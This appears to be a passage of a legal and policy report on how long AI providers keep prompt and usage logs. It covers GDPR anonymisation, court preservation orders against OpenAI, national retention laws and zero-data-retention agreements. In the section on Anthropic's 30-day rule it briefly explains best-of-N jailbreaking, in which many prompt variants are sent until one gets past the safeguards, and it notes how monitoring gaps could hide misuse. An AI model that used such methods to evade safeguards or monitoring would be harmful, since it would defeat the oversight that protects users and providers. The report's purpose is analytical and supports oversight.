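These duties justify keeping particular records for particular reasons, but not keeping a complete archive in case a future inspector asks for it, because a possible request from an unknown body is not a specified purpose. A law that defined the inspection and the records required for it would provide such a purpose, although the Court of Justice has limited how far laws may require companies to retain everybody's data.

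### Why removing names is seldom enough

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a provider could keep a truly anonymous log forever. Pseudonymising data means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately under protection. This reduces the risk to people, but whoever holds the key still holds personal data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would replace guidance from 2014. The guidelines are a draft from July 2026, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, data is anonymous if no unique combination of attributes points to one individual, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can deduce specific, meaningful information about an individual. Data that fails one of these tests needs further analysis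 and may still be anonymous.

Free text does badly on all of them. A prompt about a 61-year-old lighthouse keeper with a rare blood disease who was widowed in March contains no name, but the combination probably fits one person. A local newspaper or a hospital appointment could link the prompt to that person, and the prompt itself reveals the diagnosis. Software can find names and telephone numbers fairly reliably, but it has no fixed list of the facts that make a stranger recognisable, because that depends on what the reader already knows. Long conversations are harder still because each turn adds details, and a removal tool that misses one turn in a hundred will leave identifying details in many of these conversations. Removing every distinctive detail would solve the problem, but it would leave an inspector with little worth reading.

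According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), the chance of successful re-identification must be insignificant, though not zero, for instance because it would take disproportionate effort or because the law forbids it. A contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one, so an inspector's written promise not to identify anyone would help less than a statute that made doing so an offence.

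According to the law firm E+H, when a company wants to use anonymised data internally, the assessment of whether the data is really anonymous must also consider the company's own ability to identify people. This matters for the consumer chats that Google and Anthropic keep for years in a form that is harder to link to a person. If the text is largely intact, some of it is probably still personal data, and the companies would have to justify keeping it that long, as they would for any other personal data.

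### What the Court decided in EDPS v SRB

The leading case on pseudonymised data began after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over Banco Popular Español in June 2017. While deciding whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, the SRB invited them to comment and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several participants complained that they hadn't been told about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told them. The EU's General Court annulled that finding in 2023.

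In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the General Court's judgment. Its ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), settled several points that matter for logs. The case was brought under the regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the comments in the case related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Much of what people type into a chatbot would meet that standard, even if it names no one.

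The Court also confirmed that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people behind it, including by combining it with other sources. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach. But a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data is assessed from the controller's point of view at the time of collection. The SRB held the key linking the data to its authors, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify any of them.

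If a provider gives an inspector a table of coded accounts, times and classifier scores but keeps the key to the codes, the table may well be anonymous in the inspector's hands while remaining personal data in the provider's. When it collects the data, the provider would still have to tell its users that an inspector may receive it. Adding the prompts would change the table's status in the inspector's hands, because coding the account names doesn't disguise the text of the prompts.

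### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR part is still a proposal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so the details below could easily change.

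The Commission wanted to write the relative approach into the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council has kept the present wording, but much of the idea returns in a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation, described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people in it. If that party passed the data to someone who can, it would be processing personal data. An inspector who can't identify the users could then hold a pseudonymised log outside the GDPR, but the GDPR would apply if the inspector gave the log to a police force able to trace the accounts.

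Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes before sending their notes to a model, it would reduce the risk, but the provider couldn't argue that it had received anonymous data and was free to keep it.

A new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. The privacy campaign group noyb strongly objects in *AI* (2026), arguing that the article would presume that companies' interests prevail and that the safeguards it mentions already apply. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, noting that the balancing test survives because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers. The narrower reading fits the reference to Article 6(1)(f) better, but noyb has a point about practice, because a company starts the balancing with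 an advantage if the legislature has already named its interest.

For usage logs, the word "operate" matters more than the argument about training, because it would give abuse monitoring a firmer legal ground than it has now. It wouldn't set a retention period or remove the need to justify one. It would also do little for the provider with the hospital's notes. The Council's accompanying exception for sensitive data covers only items that end up in AI data incidentally, and patient notes in a hospital's prompts are hardly incidental. Even when the exception applies, a company that finds such items has to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

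The Council would also require companies to report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Regulators would then hear of fewer breaches and have fewer occasions to ask a company to save its logs.

### How American law differs

The United States regulates privacy largely by sector and by state. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, most other healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. An American hospital that sends patient notes to an AI provider needs a contract broadly similar to the one under Article 28, which must require the provider to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, where feasible. HIPAA doesn't set how long hospitals must keep medical records, which is mostly left to state law, but it does require them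 to keep certain compliance documents for six years. It generally doesn't cover symptoms that a person types into a consumer chatbot.

HIPAA's test for anonymity is more mechanical than the GDPR's. A hospital can treat data as de-identified once it has removed 18 listed types of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, and has no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The lighthouse keeper's prompt might meet the first standard if the month of the bereavement were removed, unless somebody at the hospital realised that the job and the disease identified the patient.

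California's consumer privacy law is closer to the European model. A business must disclose how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides that period, and may not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. The law's right to deletion is narrower than the GDPR's because it covers only information the business collected from the consumer who asks. If someone described their sister's depression to a chatbot, the sister could ask for erasure under the GDPR but would probably have no right to it in California.

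## Laws and court orders that require logs to be kept

Some laws require companies to keep computer records for a minimum period, often about six months, and American courts and investigators can stop a company from deleting particular records. Most of these duties cover technical events rather than prompts, or begin only when someone is under suspicion. The broadest known order to keep AI conversations came from a copyright lawsuit, *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. It overrode the deletion choices of ChatGPT users around the world for four and a half months in 2025.

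### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or assessing credit, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The Act's *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to make their functioning traceable.

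The Act requires both the provider and the deployer of a system to keep these logs. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, even if another company runs the underlying model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. activemind.legal's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the AAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Other laws, above all data protection law, can change the period, so the GDPR's storage limitation principle may shorten it.

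If an insurer rents a model, builds a tool on it for pricing health insurance and uses that tool in its own business, the insurer is both provider and deployer under the Act. These articles do not require the company that runs the model to keep logs, so an inspector would have to start with the insurer.

Six months is long enough for many investigations. The log of a 60-day campaign would stay complete for about four months after the campaign ended.

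But the log might not contain the text users typed. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result, but they need not include faces that matched nobody.

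Article 12 does not explicitly require prompts to be stored. For a recruitment tool, a log of times, application numbers, scores and staff decisions to overrule the tool might well be enough. But an authority could reasonably argue that nobody can trace a language model's behaviour without its prompt, because the same model behaves very differently with different text.

Most general chatbot use falls outside these rules because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and a general assistant isn't intended for any of the listed high-risk purposes. An employer that adapts a chatbot to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the logging duties. Using the same chatbot to write false invoices doesn't make it a high-risk system. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require technical documentation and, for the most capable models,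 reports of serious incidents, but they don't require usage logs.

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. A company that starts logging on 2 December 2027 won't have a full six months of records until June 2028. Many systems already on the market will remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

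### China and India

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. "Network operators" covers almost any company that runs an online service, including a chatbot. The logs must record how the network operates and any security incidents. These records would normally include connections, times and network addresses, but the law doesn't mention prompts.

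China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services both limit and require record-keeping. They forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that could identify a user. But a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activity must warn or restrict that user, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. In effect, the provider keeps technical logs on all users and content from those suspected of illegal activity, and it makes the initial decision about who is a suspect.

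Since September 2025, Chinese providers have had to label the text, images and other material their AI systems generate. If a user asks for a version without the visible label and the provider agrees, the provider must keep a log, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. Inspectors could use that log to find out who obtained fake photographs without visible labels.

India's rule is broader. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed companies, data centres and public bodies to enable logs on all their computer systems and keep them for a rolling 180 days. They must give CERT-In the logs when they report an incident or when the agency orders them to. CERT-In's guidance mentions application logs as well as firewall and server logs, but a company largely decides what its application records, so it can probably leave out prompts and still comply.

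India's data protection rules of November 2025 may require companies to keep the prompts themselves. Under rule 8, companies must keep personal data, traffic data and other logs of their processing for at least a year, so that the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. The rule takes effect in May 2027 under the published timetable. Read literally, it covers any prompt that contains personal data. On that reading, India's privacy law would give companies a stronger reason to keep chats than its cybersecurity law does.

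### Requests from American investigators

The United States has no general minimum retention period for internet or AI logs, but investigators can ask a company to save particular records. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a company that receives a request from a federal, state or local agency must preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. No judge has to approve the request, but it doesn't entitle the agency to read the records. For that the agency needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the kind of record. It would normally get a warrant for the text of private conversations.

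Congress wrote this law in 1986 for electronic communication services and for "remote computing services", which offer the public storage or processing over a network. A hosted chatbot fits the description of a remote computing service fairly well. An international inspector couldn't use the procedure directly, because only American agencies can send these requests.

A preservation request also has no effect on future records, and the Justice Department tells investigators in its manual on electronic evidence not to use one for that purpose. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and detectives write to it 25 days after a fraudster's last query, they can save only the records from the last five days of the fraud.

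An online service that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The report automatically counts as a request to preserve its contents for one year, up from 90 days before the law changed in 2024. This preservation duty covers content, including images and any text the service submits. But the law doesn't require services to search for the material, and it largely lets them decide how much of the surrounding conversation to include.

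| Duty | Who keeps the record | What they keep | Minimum period | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatically recorded events | 6 months | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | 6 months | Chinese police and regulators |
| India: 2022 directions | Companies, data centres, public bodies | System logs | 180 days | CERT-In, after an incident or by order |
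| US: section 2703(f) | Communication and computing services | Existing records covered by the request | 90 days, renewable | American investigators with legal process |
| US: child abuse reports | Online services | Contents of the report | 1 year | The National Center, then police |

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, but none of the three appears to require developers to keep usage logs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Under its retention rule, a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour reporting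 deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The Illinois law may come closer to requiring someone to inspect usage. From 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor checking whether a company had followed its own framework might ask for records of how people used the model, but the company could show only what it had chosen to keep. Reporting deadlines have the same weakness, because a developer that never stored a conversation may not discover that there was an incident to report.

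### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. Other news organisations brought similar cases. Both sides accepted that ChatGPT's logs were relevant because they could show how often it reproduced articles.

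In American civil cases, a party that expects a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting relevant evidence. OpenAI still removed API logs, temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, usually within 30 days. It argued that the tens of billions of conversations it had kept were enough. In January 2025, the newspapers asked the court to intervene. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

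OpenAI had given no clear answer by May. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from that day until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked for reconsideration two days later. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May rejected the request and explained that a user who had found a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats. The remaining chats would then be a misleading sample, however many there were.

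Suppose OpenAI keeps 10 billion chats and deletes 1 billion. If one in a million of the retained chats contains a copied article, and 100 in a million of the deleted chats do, there are 10,000 such chats among those retained and 100,000 among those deleted. A researcher who samples only the retained chats will estimate a rate of one per million, when the true rate across all 11 billion chats is ten per million. Sampling more of the retained chats won't correct the error.

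OpenAI (2025) replied on 3 June that the newspapers had no evidence that deleted chats differed from the ones users kept. It pointed out that the newspapers had admitted in court that ordinary users don't try to extract articles this way, and it argued that compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to users. The objection about evidence was fair, but the newspapers couldn't get better evidence unless somebody saved some deleted chats for comparison. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

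According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and ordinary API customers. Wang clarified on 27 May that it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI also lists ChatGPT Edu as unaffected. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their prompts or answers to preserve. OpenAI kept the saved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

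In October, the two sides agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it from 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the newspapers had named, most of them news sites, wherever the requests came from.

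The European exception removed a conflict between the court order and users' right to erasure. An American court order isn't one of the EU or member-state laws that override that right. OpenAI could have argued that it needed the chats for a legal claim, but it would have had trouble making that argument for every European user.

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The chats that the newspapers examined came mainly from OpenAI's ordinary long-term storage. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The newspapers later asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, partly because of the work of retrieving the chats and removing identifying details, and the newspapers accepted this as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports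 that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded API, Enterprise, Edu and Business customers.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant chats first. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) challenged the order on grounds of privacy and proportionality, but Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI says that it complied and that its access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

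According to a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July by the news organisations suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the 20 million chats, or about 950 per chat. Wang called that version "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January. OpenAI supplied a less redacted one a week later, with about a week left in the period for gathering evidence.

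In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Most of them seem to have come from a set of 78 million de-identified chats that OpenAI had assembled by June 2023 to test how often ChatGPT repeated its training text. An inspector who finds that a company has deleted its main log should therefore ask about copies that engineers made for other purposes.

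In the July motion, the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of excessive redaction and also allege that it destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats after the lawsuit began, and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could readily search. They also allege that it replaced over a million chats in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, the replacements would make up roughly 9 per cent of the sample. The plaintiffs say the resulting sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, a common way for news articles to get into its answers.

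OpenAI disputes these allegations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence. The motion's claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, in which both sides refer to the separate data tables that OpenAI created because of the order. The claim about missing sample chats is more plausible, since OpenAI had to find replacements. If OpenAI deleted some of the originals after 26 September, the order no longer forbade this, but the general duty to preserve evidence still applied.

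The missing chats matter because OpenAI now relies on the sample. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked for a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats. That is about one in 830,000, but the figure is only as reliable as the sample. On 2 November, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the ruling was still pending. OpenAI's list of the year's court decisions includes none on sanctions, though the list is selective.

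### What a preservation order can reach

A forward-looking order applies to any data the company hasn't yet deleted and any it goes on to record. OpenAI says the data it saved runs from April to September 2025, although the order came in mid-May. The 30-day retention period probably explains the earlier start, because chats that users had deleted in mid-April were still waiting for permanent removal.

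The order came 503 days after the Times filed its lawsuit. If OpenAI deleted every API log after 30 days, the logs from the first 473 of those days, or 94 per cent of the period, were already gone. An order in the first week would have saved nearly all of them, though not prompts or answers covered by zero data retention.

A court can occasionally order a company to start recording data. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start logging visitor data that its servers had until then held only in working memory. The court reasoned that data held in memory, even briefly, was already stored information that the site could produce as evidence. The same reasoning could apply to prompts, which also pass through a provider's memory. But such an order can't recover earlier requests, and a company may stop serving a country rather than comply,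 as TorrentSpy did when it blocked visitors from the United States.

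## Zero data retention agreements

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, a provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request, so the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI produced nothing from ZDR customers. But a provider still keeps some records about these customers, and it stores their text when they use certain features. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether customers should be able to use the most capable models without any retention.

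### Who can get an agreement

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers ZDR to consumers, and business customers need approval. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Anthropic offers ZDR only for its API and for Claude Code, its programming tool, so a company's ordinary Claude chats don't qualify.

Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation. If an insurer with ZDR sets up a second organisation for a new subsidiary, Anthropic keeps the subsidiary's requests for the standard retention period until it enables ZDR there too. According to Anthropic, an employer's agreement also doesn't cover Claude Code sessions under a programmer's personal login, although the employer can block such logins.

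Companies with sensitive data don't always need ZDR. For American health data, Anthropic recommends a separate HIPAA arrangement, which lets Anthropic keep data under encryption and access controls.

There is no public figure for the share of AI traffic under ZDR. Anthropic says its 2026 talks with customers about retention included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the American banks that regulators class as globally important. This suggests that large companies care about retention, but it doesn't show how many have ZDR or how much they use the models. A provider could probably calculate the share from its billing records without reading any prompts, so an inspector should ask for it early.

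### What happens to a request

When the insurer's claims handler asks a question under ZDR, the provider holds the text in memory while the model processes it. Classifiers can check the prompt and the answer during this time. The provider then returns the answer and discards the text. OpenAI says its existing safety checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually, so they can't compare a request with the same person's earlier requests.

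OpenAI partly makes up for this by blocking more requests on the spot. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the rules for models that the company considers especially capable of helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI may suspend any customer's access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. For ZDR customers, it may also reject individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It applies the threshold to a whole organisation or to a safety identifier, a code that a customer can assign to each of its users. OpenAI must therefore keep some count of suspicious requests after the text is gone.

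Some technical data also outlasts the answer, though an inspector who arrived a week later would find none of it. OpenAI's 24-hour tensor cache still applies, and its background mode for slow requests stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. Anthropic holds cached tensors only in memory, but it keeps customers' templates for formatting answers until 24 hours after their last use.

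OpenAI also offers a weaker control called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Like ZDR, it keeps prompts and outputs out of the abuse monitoring logs, but it still lets OpenAI's two main text interfaces save responses for the customer's later use. ZDR prevents this even if the customer's software requests it. The newer interface, the Responses API, saves responses for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out. With the default settings, a customer under Modified Abuse Monitoring may therefore leave as much text with OpenAI as an ordinary customer does, but in a different store.

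| Type of data sent to OpenAI | No special control | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question through the Responses API, default settings | Abuse log: up to 30 days. Saved response: at least 30 days | Saved response: at least 30 days | No lasting copy |
| Conversation the customer stores with OpenAI | Abuse log and conversation: until deleted | Conversation: until deleted | Conversation: until deleted |
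| Overnight batch | Abuse log: up to 30 days. Batch: until deleted | Batch: until deleted | Batch: until deleted |
| Image flagged as possible child abuse material | Kept for human review | Kept for human review | Kept for human review |

### Features outside the agreement

Anthropic's ZDR has similar gaps. It doesn't cover batches, uploaded files or code that the model runs on Anthropic's machines. A ZDR customer can usually still use these features, but Anthropic then stores the data for the feature's normal period. (A customer under the HIPAA arrangement gets an error message instead.) An engineer could easily lose ZDR coverage by accident. For example, newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter their results, so ZDR doesn't cover them unless the developer switches the filtering off.

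For AI agents, whether Anthropic keeps a transcript depends on who runs the software around the model. If the insurer runs an agent on its own computers and only calls the model through the API, the commands and screenshots stay with the insurer, and Anthropic keeps no transcript. If the insurer uses Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the transcript until the insurer deletes it, so a customer with something to hide would presumably run the agent itself.

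A company between the user and the provider may also keep the text. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, passes requests to OpenAI and other providers. Salesforce's software first replaces names and other sensitive details with placeholders. The provider answers and retains nothing, and the software puts the details back. But Salesforce can record the original prompt, the masked prompt and both versions of the answer in the customer's storage, and the customer decides how long to keep them.

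Shrivastava and Gupta worked from the companies' documentation and did not test the systems. If the description is right, the Salesforce record would be more useful to an inspector than a provider's log, which would contain placeholders instead of names. But the Salesforce record exists only if the customer has chosen to keep it.

### What the provider still has

OpenAI keeps account, usage and billing data about ZDR customers, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Because providers must report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI also scans the images and files that customers send. It retains any image that a classifier flags as possible abuse material so that a person can review it.

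The companies differ most in how they treat other flagged content. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep the prompts and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI normally keeps no text from a ZDR customer, even if a classifier has flagged it.

If a fraud campaign runs under ZDR, only flagged requests can survive. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged one request in ten and Anthropic kept them all, an inspector could still read a tenth of the campaign's requests up to two years later. OpenAI would normally keep none of them. At Anthropic, the inspector might see more than a tenth of the campaign's content, because the stored prompt for a flagged twentieth turn may contain the previous nineteen, but conversations with no flagged requests would be lost.

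### Storage outside the United States

OpenAI lets customers store content in nine regions outside the United States, including Europe, India and Japan. To use one of these regions, a customer must get approval for abuse monitoring controls and sign a contract amendment on retention. Most regions require either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention. Europe also accepts two arrangements under which OpenAI keeps some content.

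Customers who choose regional storage therefore tend to leave fewer readable logs. Suppose a French hospital chooses European storage under ZDR to satisfy its regulator. Any batches and files it uploads will be stored in Europe, where a French inspector can get them more easily, but its ordinary prompts won't be stored at all. Under the default settings, OpenAI would have kept logs of those prompts for up to 30 days, but outside Europe.

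### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. It required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for both models on every platform that offered them. Anthropic calls models under this rule Covered Models. Customers with zero data retention agreements could keep their existing terms for older models, but to use the new ones they had to turn on retention in at least one workspace (a separate area of their account). The API rejected requests to the new models from workspaces without retention.

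Anthropic argued that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A safeguard that looks nearly perfect on single requests can therefore fail against an attacker who keeps trying. But this example is weak support for keeping the text, because most of the 500 attempts fail, and if the classifiers flag them, counting flags per account will reveal the attack. OpenAI already applies such thresholds to ZDR customers, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results it would need to do the same.

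The argument is stronger when every request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might routinely ask either question. Both requests could go unflagged, and a system without access to both conversations would probably miss the pattern.

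Anthropic also cited its customers' own security. Some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring an account's traffic for unusual behaviour.

### How customers reacted

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule, Babu reported for Reuters on 10 June, citing The Verge. The concern was about customer data and confidential information. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have had a copy of the questions.

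Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the objections of companies in regulated industries. Once a provider stores a bank's data, the bank has to treat the provider as another trusted data vendor, which means notifying its own customers and changing contracts. Some companies also hold privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, with strict rules about who may read them. They wanted their existing trained and cleared reviewers, not Anthropic's staff, to look at anything the system flagged. The announcement promotes a replacement for the policy these companies objected to and quotes only satisfied customers, but its list of objections is credible because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own policy.

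In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI said it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system for finding patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI staff.

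On 1 September, 84 days after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 under ZDR until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. That system lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change because, as The Stack noted, the new system still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

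Anthropic has also changed how it describes human access. The June version of its policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, said that employees could see a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The current version allows human review only through a controlled access path, and cites flagged content as an example. This gives Anthropic more discretion over when its staff may read a conversation, although both versions promise a tamper-proof log of every access.

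### The rule for Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still requires at least 30 days' retention by default for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated a covered model on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers may use the model under ZDR for their internal business applications, but only for a limited time while they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic may change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

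A bank with the exemption could therefore let its analysts use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their ordinary prompts, but the 30-day rule would apply to a public chatbot the bank built on the same model. An inspector would need to know which application sent a request before concluding that a log should exist.

The exemption may not last much longer. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's documentation already calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR", which suggests the company expects customers to move away from it, at least for its best models.

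### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI reserves the right to notify a customer in writing and then make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for that customer. It can then apply either of two arrangements.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. The rest of the customer's traffic stays under the existing terms. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it.

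OpenAI described a similar practice in its April 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for GPT-5.5. For customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work or make products that help people write code, OpenAI would either preserve content flagged as a severe cybersecurity risk or arrange for the customer to share information about threats.

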